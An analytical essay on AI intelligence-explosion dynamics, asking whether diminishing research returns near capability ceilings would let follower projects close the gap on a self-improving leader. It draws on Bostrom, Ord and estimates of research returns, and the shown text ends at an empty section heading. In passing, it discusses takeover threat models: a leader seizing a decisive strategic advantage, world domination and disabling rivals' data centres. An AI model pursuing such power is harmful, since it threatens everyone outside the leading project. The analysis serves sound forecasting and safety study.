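# Would diminishing returns near capability ceilings let followers catch a self-improving AI leader?

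## What is the argument that limits would let followers catch up?

People improve AI systems by devising training methods, writing code, running experiments and working out what went wrong. AI systems now do part of this work. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives early examples, such as a system that designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices and systems that help write the code for new AI systems. Ord adds that leading companies increasingly talk of giving an AI system more of the job of building its successor. If AI comes to do most of the research, each improvement speeds up the search for the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

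Several projects would probably be developing self-improving AI at once, from different starting points. The *leader* is the project whose AI systems are the most capable and do most of the research that improves them. A *follower* is a project behind the leader that is still improving its own systems. Many writers fear that self-improvement would put the leader so far ahead that no rival could catch up. One reply is that ideas run out and physics sets limits, the leader reaches those limits first, and the followers then narrow the gap.

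### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. The *lag* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The *level gap* is how far the leader's capability exceeds the follower's at one moment, usually expressed as a ratio. Much confusion comes from treating the two as the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an analysis of agreements to restrain AI development, also distinguishes them.

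How far a follower trails in capability depends on how late it is and how fast capability grows. Capability has no agreed unit, so people often use *effective compute* instead, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates its growth from three trends: computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Multiplied together, these give a little over 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. At that pace, a follower six months behind has roughly a third of the leader's effective compute. If self-improvement pushed growth to a thousandfold a year, the same six-month delay would leave the leader with more than thirty times the follower's effective compute.

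A *ceiling* is a level that further research cannot raise, because of physics, mathematics or the information available. Growth towards a ceiling usually traces an *S-curve*: slow at first, then fast, then flat. The simplest equation for one, which Ord uses as an illustration, is exponential growth with a brake:

$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

Here $A$ is capability, $\dot{A}$ its rate of change, $k$ the growth rate far below the ceiling, and $K$ the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the system still grows at 90% of its original percentage rate, and an observer would have trouble telling the curve from an exponential. At nine tenths of the ceiling, it grows at 10% of that rate.

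### Bostrom's case for a widening gap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known case for a runaway leader in chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). It begins with a schematic equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimization power* is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. At first the effort comes from the project's staff and the wider world. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point where the system itself starts to supply more of the effort than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in capability also increases the effort behind the next one.

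With constant recalcitrance, and an AI that supplies all of the effort, the equation gives exponential growth. Bostrom also works through a more dramatic case. Suppose recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, and the system was doubling every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the equation runs off to infinity. Put a follower on the same curve six months behind. The level gap is about 1.3 to 1 when the leader reaches the crossover, 2.3 to 1 a year later, and nearly 8 to 1 at month 17. The lag is six months throughout. (Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and nobody should read the numbers as a forecast.)

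Bostrom compares this to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the front rider passes the top and accelerates down the far side, the gap between them grows, even though the second rider has done nothing wrong.

The worked example in chapter 5 follows the same pattern. An AI takes one year to climb from human level to strong superintelligence, by which Bostrom means intelligence vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, where it begins to drive its own improvement, and three more to finish the climb. The leader starts six months before its nearest rival, so their climbs overlap, but the leader finishes at month 12 and the rival reaches the crossover only at month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination,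 and that the leader could make it permanent by disabling the competing projects.

Bostrom grants that the acceleration ends. Recalcitrance may rise again once engineers have fixed the most glaring inefficiencies, and the growth equations stop applying as a system approaches the physical limits of information processing. But his example stops when the leader wins. The follower, if left alone, would reach strong superintelligence at month 18, and Bostrom does not ask whether the leader might by then have improved by another factor of a thousand or by only a few percent.

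Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, approached the same omission differently. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace wrote out the chapter's reasoning as numbered steps and had to add an assumption to connect them, that recalcitrance "will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence". People who expect followers to catch up either reject that assumption or think recalcitrance will grow soon after superintelligence is reached. In the cyclist analogy, the front rider reaches flat ground at the bottom of the hill while the other is still coming down at speed.

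### The reply in five premises

Spelled out, the catch-up argument needs all of the following:

1. Near a ceiling, the same amount of research buys less and less improvement.
2. The leader gets near the ceiling first.
3. The followers, being lower down, are still on the steep part of the curve.
4. The level gap therefore shrinks.
5. It shrinks before the leader can use its lead decisively.

The premise about falling returns covers both *fishing-out* and a capability ceiling. In fishing-out, researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. This can happen far below any ceiling, and whether a growing population of AI researchers can offset it is an open empirical question. Ord points out that the usual economic models of research include fishing-out but no ceiling, so diminishing returns in them can slow progress but never stop it. A model needs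 an additional term to produce a plateau. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a term of roughly this kind, "frontier hardening", which makes further improvement less productive as capability advances.

Ord also sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if capability has a ceiling. In his sketch, progress starts as an exponential at human speed. As AI takes over the research, each cycle of the feedback loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Training runs and experiments take some minimum time, so the cycle eventually stops shortening and growth settles into a much faster exponential. Capability levels off only after that. A follower on the same path loses ground while the leader's growth rate is climbing, and regains it only when the leader levels off.

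The leader reaches the ceiling first almost by definition if everyone is climbing towards the same one, but they may not be. Ord's list of possible ceilings includes the limits of a particular kind of chip, a particular family of algorithms, a project's training data, and the AI it started from. A follower with worse data could level off early and stay below the leader indefinitely. The leader could also get stuck at the limit of one approach while a follower finds a better one and overtakes it. Likewise, followers are on the steep part of the curve only if they have the computers to keep climbing and nobody stops them.

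If those premises hold, the capability gap shrinks mostly because growth slows, even if the follower stays just as far behind in time. Once growth near the ceiling has slowed to 10% a year, a six-month lag amounts to a capability gap of about 5%. But the size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. If the leader's system is right 99.9% of the time and the follower's is right 99% of the time, they are less than one percentage point apart, but the follower's system makes ten times as many mistakes. Which of these numbers matters depends on what the system is for.

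The argument depends most on the timing premise. The other premises describe curves, but this one also depends on what the leader wants to do, how fast it can do it, and where on the curve it becomes possible. Call the lowest capability level at which a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage over rivals who have not reached it the *decisive threshold*. If the threshold is just under the ceiling, a leader may never get far enough ahead of its rivals to exploit it. If it is far below the ceiling, the leader crosses it while still accelerating. Bostrom's "sustainability threshold", a capability level from which an unopposed power could go on to secure its long-term future, suggests that this might happen. In that case, the leader could disable a follower's data centres at month 13 and prevent the convergence that would have come at month 18.

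### Catching up by copying

Followers also close gaps by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, studying its products, and sometimes stealing its secrets. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind in cycling, which slows the leader and helps the riders sheltered behind. A rider who drops too far back loses that shelter. Similarly, a project that is very far behind may be unable to understand what the leader is doing, let alone copy it.

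Leaks and a shared ceiling on capability would each narrow the gaps between projects, even without the other. The difference matters because a leader can reduce leaks by tightening security, but it can't move a ceiling that way. Bostrom suggests that a project staffed by AI would find security easier because it would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

*Agreements Have a Clock* makes the separation explicit by modeling a follower's own research and the diffusion of the leader's knowledge as separate terms. In that model, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, though diffusion may shrink the gap considerably. Diffusion alone can't put the follower ahead because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader in the model slows down by choice, so a gap can also shrink when neither side is running out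 of ideas.

It also makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a modelling study of AI competition, attributes the end of Britain's machinery monopoly and of American dominance in semiconductors to "diffusion, imitation, and diminishing returns". Only diminishing returns are a matter of limits. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have matched expensive proprietary ones after a delay of often less than a year. Followers kept that lag short while effective compute at the frontier was still growing about tenfold a year, so published methods, copying and cheaper computing seem a likelier explanation than a leader nearing a ceiling.

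In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to Bostrom by arguing that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it. To out-compete the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. This is a serious reason to doubt that one project would come to dominate the future, but it too rests on size and diffusion, and would be just as strong if there were no ceiling.

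### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

The argument usually appears only in parts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) come closest to its core in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where they argue that returns to computing power diminish so strongly that even companies that scale up exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage. Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three, explain the intuition most plainly. When a measure of performance has an upper bound, the frontier model nears it sooner, but both models eventually reach a region where the score hardly changes. They add that this result holds for every measure with an upper bound but fails for many without one. In both papers, however, the leader pulls ahead by spending more on training, and its AI does not improve itself, so neither paper tests the case that worries Bostrom.

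In his older essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman argues that returns will fall because every feedback loop so far has met some limiting factor. He expected the generative AI of the GPT-4 period to level off well short of superhuman general intelligence unless researchers found ways to add abilities such as memory. That forecast has proved a poor guide to where the limits lie. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that have already settled open mathematical problems and found nearly a thousand security holes in Linux. They too expect frictions to eventually slow explosive growth into an S-curve, but say that nobody knows at what point this will happen. Newman also thought a series of S-curves more likely than a single one. This weakens the case for catch-up as much as it supports it, because a project that finds the next curve first can pull ahead again.

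The opposing view is that once AI does the AI research, any gap can only grow, and ever faster. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They don't endorse it, but they find versions of it in statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner states flatly that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Ord pays attention to plateaus but still expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

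In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that one project could get decisively ahead even if the transition is gradual. He is answering an imagined opponent who expects rivals to stay close, because the leading nations of the Industrial Revolution always had peers to keep them in check and the rest of the world will be having an intelligence explosion too. *Decisive Economic Advantage* raises the concern that the economic gap can keep growing even after followers' AI systems have caught up, because a leader can turn a temporary lead into income and the income into more computing infrastructure.

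## Do research ideas run out faster than AI can find them?

If research ideas get harder to find, this will slow a self-improving leader only if the effort needed for each new improvement grows faster than the AI's capacity for research. Economists have measured for decades how quickly ideas get harder to find, but only in fields where humans do the research.

### Harder ideas in ordinary industries

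The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. In Jones's model, the pace of discovery depends on how much research is being done and how much has already been discovered. Earlier discoveries help with later ones, but they also use up the easy ideas. If the second effect is strong enough, percentage growth slows over time when the research force stays the same size, and steady growth requires a research force that keeps expanding.

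Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of their research. In all their data, which cover industries, products and individual firms, the first has risen substantially while the second has fallen sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up that pace for decades, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to an earlier draft of the paper covered in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). What's New Under the Sun's survey of this and other studies, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes the same rise in effort across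 varied fields.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring research productivity by the effort each doubling takes. By its count, chips are 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so a doubling now adds vastly more than a doubling did then. It argues that there is no reason to be surprised that this takes many more people, or to treat exponential growth as the default. This is a fair objection to the word "productivity", but it matters less for comparing a leader with a follower, because the gap between their levels is itself a ratio and the relevant quantity is the effort needed for the next doubling.

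### When a growing research force outruns harder ideas

Let $A$ be the level of software, $E$ the research effort going into it, and $c$ a constant. The law is then

$$\dot{A} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent $\beta$ measures fishing-out. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

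$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed number of human researchers the top of the fraction stays put while the bottom rises, so growth slows whenever $\beta$ is above zero. To hold growth steady, effort has to rise by $\beta/\lambda$ percent for every 1% gain in software. Turn that ratio upside down and the result is the returns to software research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

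This fits the definition of $r$ as the number of software doublings per doubling of all research effort to date, because when effort grows exponentially, the total to date grows at the same percentage rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

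If $r$ is above 1, then $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ and the growth rate climbs as software improves. If $r$ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows. (A real leader would also be buying more chips with its revenue, so fixed hardware is the harder test.)

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turn this into doubling times in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If we ignore duplicated effort ($\lambda = 1$), each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The first row below is their example, and the other two use the same formula. In every row, the first doubling takes a month.

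| $r$ | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Days taken by the first five doublings | Outcome on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | roughly a thirtyfold gain in the first year, then slower |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | roughly a 4,000-fold gain every year |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | the equation runs off to infinity during the fifth month |

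In the last row, each doubling takes about 60% more research than the previous one. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the leader still accelerates because its research force doubles each time. Its gap in level over a rival a fixed time behind also widens. Bloom and colleagues show that $\beta$ is above zero in ordinary industries, but this doesn't imply that a self-improving leader would slow down, which requires $\beta$ to be above $\lambda$.

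In Moore's law, the standard example of ideas running out, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while growth held steady, so research effort doubled about every ten years while chip density doubled every two. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, or an $r$ of 5. Forethought cites earlier work by Davidson with similar figures for the price of computing, about 7 over the history of hardware and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. These may be somewhat high, since factories also improved through practice and larger production runs. Chip research didn't explode, because people were doing it rather than chips, and doubling a chip's density doesn't double the number of engineers.

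In the top row, a leader with an $r$ of 0.7 is slowing down but still gains about thirtyfold in its first year. Forethought puts this at roughly the recent pace of progress, with hardware growth included.

$r$ must fall to zero at the physical limits of the hardware. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to be just above the level of human researchers, and the further above that level they are, the longer $r$ can stay above 1.

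### Estimates of r

We can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the research, because the same law should apply to human researchers. We do this by comparing how many times software efficiency doubled in a field with how many times research effort doubled over the same years.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, did this first for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training such systems to a given standard doubled about every nine months. They measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their median estimate of $r$ was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in four other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic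 puzzles. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review that reports those figures, concludes that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion, though it warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

Eth and Davidson adjust the Epoch numbers. The efficiency studies leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or giving a model tools, and counting those might double $r$. New software also gives AI entirely new abilities, and counting those might double $r$ again. That takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers in the past had a growing supply of computers and the AI in their scenario would not. The adjustments are judgement calls, and the threshold is in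 the middle of the final range.

Most of the studies also track how efficiently people can train a system, while the size of an AI research force depends on how efficiently a trained system runs. OpenAI found the two improving at nearly the same rate in image recognition, with doubling times of 16 and 15 months, so the difference may not matter much. Counting authors is cruder, because it misses any change in the average researcher's ability and credits people with progress that may have come from their computers.

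Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing as research effort, weighting each by its share of spending. On a path of steady growth, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency, staff at leading companies and the computing power available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an $r$ of about 1, right at the threshold.

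That answer depends heavily on the estimate of software progress, and the threefold figure is only the first of several that the paper lists. With everything else unchanged, $r$ is 2.1 using the tenfold annual gain that Ho estimated in 2026 for the whole process of building a model, and under 0.4 using the 1.5-fold gain that another study found for small training runs. People who disagree about whether AI research would explode may be disagreeing about the rate of software progress, which is poorly measured.

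### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. If the number of experiments limits progress, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for results. This is the compute-bottleneck objection, and such a bottleneck could prevent the acceleration even where $r$ looks comfortably high.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of thinking and experimental computing. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful thinking can make up for scarce computing, and an explosion requires only the familiar condition that $r$ be above 1. If it is exactly 1, computing has a fixed share $s$ of the weight in research, and $r$ must exceed $1/(1-s)$,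 which is 2 when computing's share is half.

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

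The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing come from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as pay rose relative to the price of computing. The data run from 2014 to 2024 but cover only 27 company-years because some of the companies are young. The first estimate, which uses raw computing power, is 2.58, making thinking and computing easy substitutes. The second instead measures computing by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. That estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make the two inputs useless without each other.

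The contradiction arises because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw computing became much cheaper, and companies shifted spending towards it, as buyers do when they can replace one thing with another. But models grew so quickly that a single experiment at near-frontier size became more expensive. Companies still shifted spending towards experiments, which suggests they couldn't easily replace them with labour.

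The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much of it as it used for training. That ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong". A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests a very different split, with final training runs taking only 10% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development that year.

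Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A huge AI workforce could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more informative experiments and stop runs once their results are clear. It could also turn to work that needs few large experiments, such as fine-tuning and prompting, or to a different kind of AI. Eth and Davidson also argue that although each new generation takes months to train, more efficient software can shorten the training.

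The strength of the first reply depends on how large experiments have to be. If a useful run stays the same size, better software keeps reducing the compute it needs. But if it has to be close to the size of a frontier run, that size grows as software improves, and a fixed stock of chips can run no more useful experiments than before. Learning from smaller runs only helps so much. In the Whitfill and Wu model, being able to extrapolate from runs a thousand times smaller doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if that factor stays fixed. To change them, the AI has to keep getting better at extrapolating, or at getting more out of each run in some other way.

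### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the efficiency of the main training stage improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Much of what researchers discovered was useful mainly to people with many chips.

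This is awkward for the whole idea of effective compute, which multiplies hardware by software as if each worked independently of the other. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative. With $C$ for capability and $T$ for training compute,

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Here better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to use them. If the supply of chips stops growing, capability levels off at $T^2$, however much the algorithms improve. A leader in this position would stall for lack of hardware while it still had plenty of good ideas. A follower with as many chips could then catch up, but one with fewer would level off at a lower capability.

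The same paper also suggests a reading more favorable to an intelligence explosion: researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, though academic groups with few chips already do some of this. An AI trying to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for such methods from the start. No one knows whether it would find as many, because the frontier companies have never had to try.

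An AI could also run out of useful ideas in one part of the work while many remain in others. Suppose a training method has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if it cuts that step's compute to zero, the whole method is only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room left to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI learns to help with the remaining parts. An estimate of $r$ averaged over ten years of human research would not reveal this pattern.

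### What the 2026 evidence adds

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI is getting more out of each experiment. They gave AI models eight research problems of the kind that leading companies work on, such as choosing training data. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that reaches that attempt's score with half the computing gets a multiplier of 2.

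Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

A multiplier of 2 has the same effect as running each experiment on a chip twice as fast, so the trend bears directly on the compute bottleneck. The replies to Whitfill and Wu depend on an ability that keeps improving, as this one has. Two side experiments provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Making an older model think longer between experiments raised its efficiency by 38%, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Models are also getting better at predicting an experiment's result, which can save running it. Their predictions are now about halfway between a naive guess and the best that random noise allows.

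TasteVal is much less informative about fishing-out. Every model starts each problem from the same place, so the test can't show whether the next improvement to a frontier system is harder to find than the last. It measures how fast effective research effort is growing, but it doesn't measure $\beta$.

The final scores are still some evidence of falling returns. Models' best score within the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration in 2026. Models are reaching good solutions much sooner but then apparently have trouble improving on them much, which is how fishing-out would look within a single problem.

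The models also didn't come up with anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the submitted solutions. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined or modified published methods, and none contained an invented component. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no inventions either. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modifications. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention to improve results, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

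Real research is also messier than the test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier roughly halved, though with so few problems that drop could be chance. The test also gives every participant a problem, whereas much of the skill in research is choosing one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people.

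Clearer evidence of falling returns comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, then levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that the agents found the easy improvements but couldn't find the harder ones. However, this result covers only one generation of agents, and the feedback loop replaces each generation with a better one. The value of $r$ depends on whether each generation can find enough new improvements to produce the next.

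The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and a new record that November was above that trend. Across models, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with about 15 more points. The trend is therefore equivalent to effective compute growing nearly tenfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate. The relationship between computing power and score has remained nearly linear over many orders of magnitude, with no visible bend towards a ceiling.

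A straight line is compatible with almost any value of $r$. If effort grows steadily, software does too, and $r$ sets only the ratio between their growth rates. The index also mixes better software with bigger computers. If staff and computing kept growing at their old pace, a lasting upward bend would be evidence that the loop was closing, while a downward bend would suggest that ideas were running short.

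Cunningham and colleagues use the index to estimate how much each extra point helps with research. With an $r$ of about 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and the index had risen 16 points since coding agents first appeared, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and even 9% is too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration. But they expect each point to help more as AI improves.

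Their calculation leaves out any gain from choosing better experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Since December 2025, the TasteVal multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index, so each point is equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing. If frontier research behaves like these eight problems and AI directs all of it, the combined effect passes the threshold for most of the plausible range of the other inputs. If human researchers still take a third of the research budget, the effect passes the threshold only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

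## When does a slowing leader lose its lead?

Nobody knows when a self-improving leader would slow down. The simplest way to see how a slowdown would affect its lead is to assume the follower gets no help. The follower makes the same progress some months later, without copying anything or learning from the leader's mistakes.

### The level gap is the leader's recent growth

Let $A(t)$ be the leader's capability at time $t$, $g$ its growth rate and $L$ the lag. The follower is then at $A(t-L)$, where the leader was one lag ago, and the logarithm of the level gap is

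$$\ln\frac{A(t)}{A(t-L)} = \int_{t-L}^{t} g(s)\,ds = \bar{g}\,L$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the leader's average growth rate over the past lag period. The follower is behind by exactly the amount the leader has grown since it was at the follower's present level. If the leader's growth slows from tenfold a year to a doubling a year, the ratio at a six-month lag falls from 3.2 to 1.4, even though the follower does nothing differently.

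The gap changes at a rate that is just as simple:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A(t)}{A(t-L)} = g(t) - g(t-L)$$

The ratio rises while the leader is growing faster than it was one lag ago, and falls once the leader is growing more slowly. The equation has no term for imitation, and any lasting slowdown lowers the ratio, even without a ceiling.

The growth rate has to fall, though, not just stop rising. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives the same equation for national economies and compares two versions of one developing country, one that gets an AI growth boost immediately and one that gets it ten years late. The boost builds up over 15 years to 16 percentage points of extra growth a year and then stays there. The income gap between the two versions widens until year 25, when it is almost fivefold, and never narrows afterwards. Latham-Proença writes that the model "contains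 no force that closes" the gap.

Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion has a similar stretch just before the final plateau. When the leader stopped accelerating, a follower would still be as far behind as it had ever been, measured as a ratio.

### Lag, ratio and difference

The lead can also be measured as an absolute difference, $A(t) - A(t-L)$. If capability means the number of AI workers each side can run, the ratio is how many times more workers the leader has, and the difference is how many it has left after matching the follower one for one. The two can move in opposite directions.

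Suppose the leader's capability grows as time squared, so that after $t$ years it is $t^2$. This is what the research equation gives on fixed hardware when $r$ is two thirds and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, but there is no ceiling. With a lag of one year:

| Years since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference |
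|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 1.56 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 1.23 | 19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,801 | 1.02 | 199 |

The ratio approaches 1, but the difference grows by two units every year, without limit. The follower is therefore catching up as measured by the ratio, but falling further behind as measured by the leader's surplus of AI workers. Stronger fishing-out can shrink the difference too. If capability grew only as the square root of time, the ratio would approach 1 and the difference would approach zero, even without a ceiling. Linear growth keeps the difference constant, so it separates the cases where the difference widens from those where it shrinks.

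A shared ceiling always closes both the capability gap and the time lag eventually, because the leader can't advance past it. If the leader reached the ceiling and stopped, the follower would get there one year later and the lag would vanish. Before that, the lag would stay at one year even as the curve flattened, just as it does in every row of the table. Diminishing returns therefore don't bring the follower to any given level sooner, and only reduce how far ahead the leader is when the follower gets there.

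A follower's lag can be measured in two ways. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's estimate, separates the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the frontier was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal if the follower travels the leader's path at the leader's speed. For Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot's July 2026 model, the backward-looking gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forward-looking gap, to the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was about 11 months on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, and nearer nine on the trend for the fastest-improving Chinese companies. These are extrapolations from a few models, but the much longer forward-looking gap suggests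 that the follower is not keeping pace with the leader.

The measured gap also depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, which can't go above 100, the same model was only about 1.5 months behind. A bounded score can make a leader appear to slow just because it has few points left to gain. scaling01 tried to correct for this by stretching the top of the scale, but the Chinese companies still appeared to be improving faster on that index, so the bound can't be the whole explanation. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

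Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months, or about 7 points. At the usual rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in computing power, an 8-point lead is equivalent to having about 3.4 times as much computing power.

The two figures in that estimate fit the fixed-lag equation only loosely. A gap of eight points and four months implies that the frontier rises 24 points a year, but its trend since 2024 is about 14. Some of the mismatch probably arises because the frontier jumps when companies release new models. A new frontier model may exceed the follower's score by several points on the day it comes out, which widens the gap in points but not in months.

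### An S-curve measured in orders of magnitude

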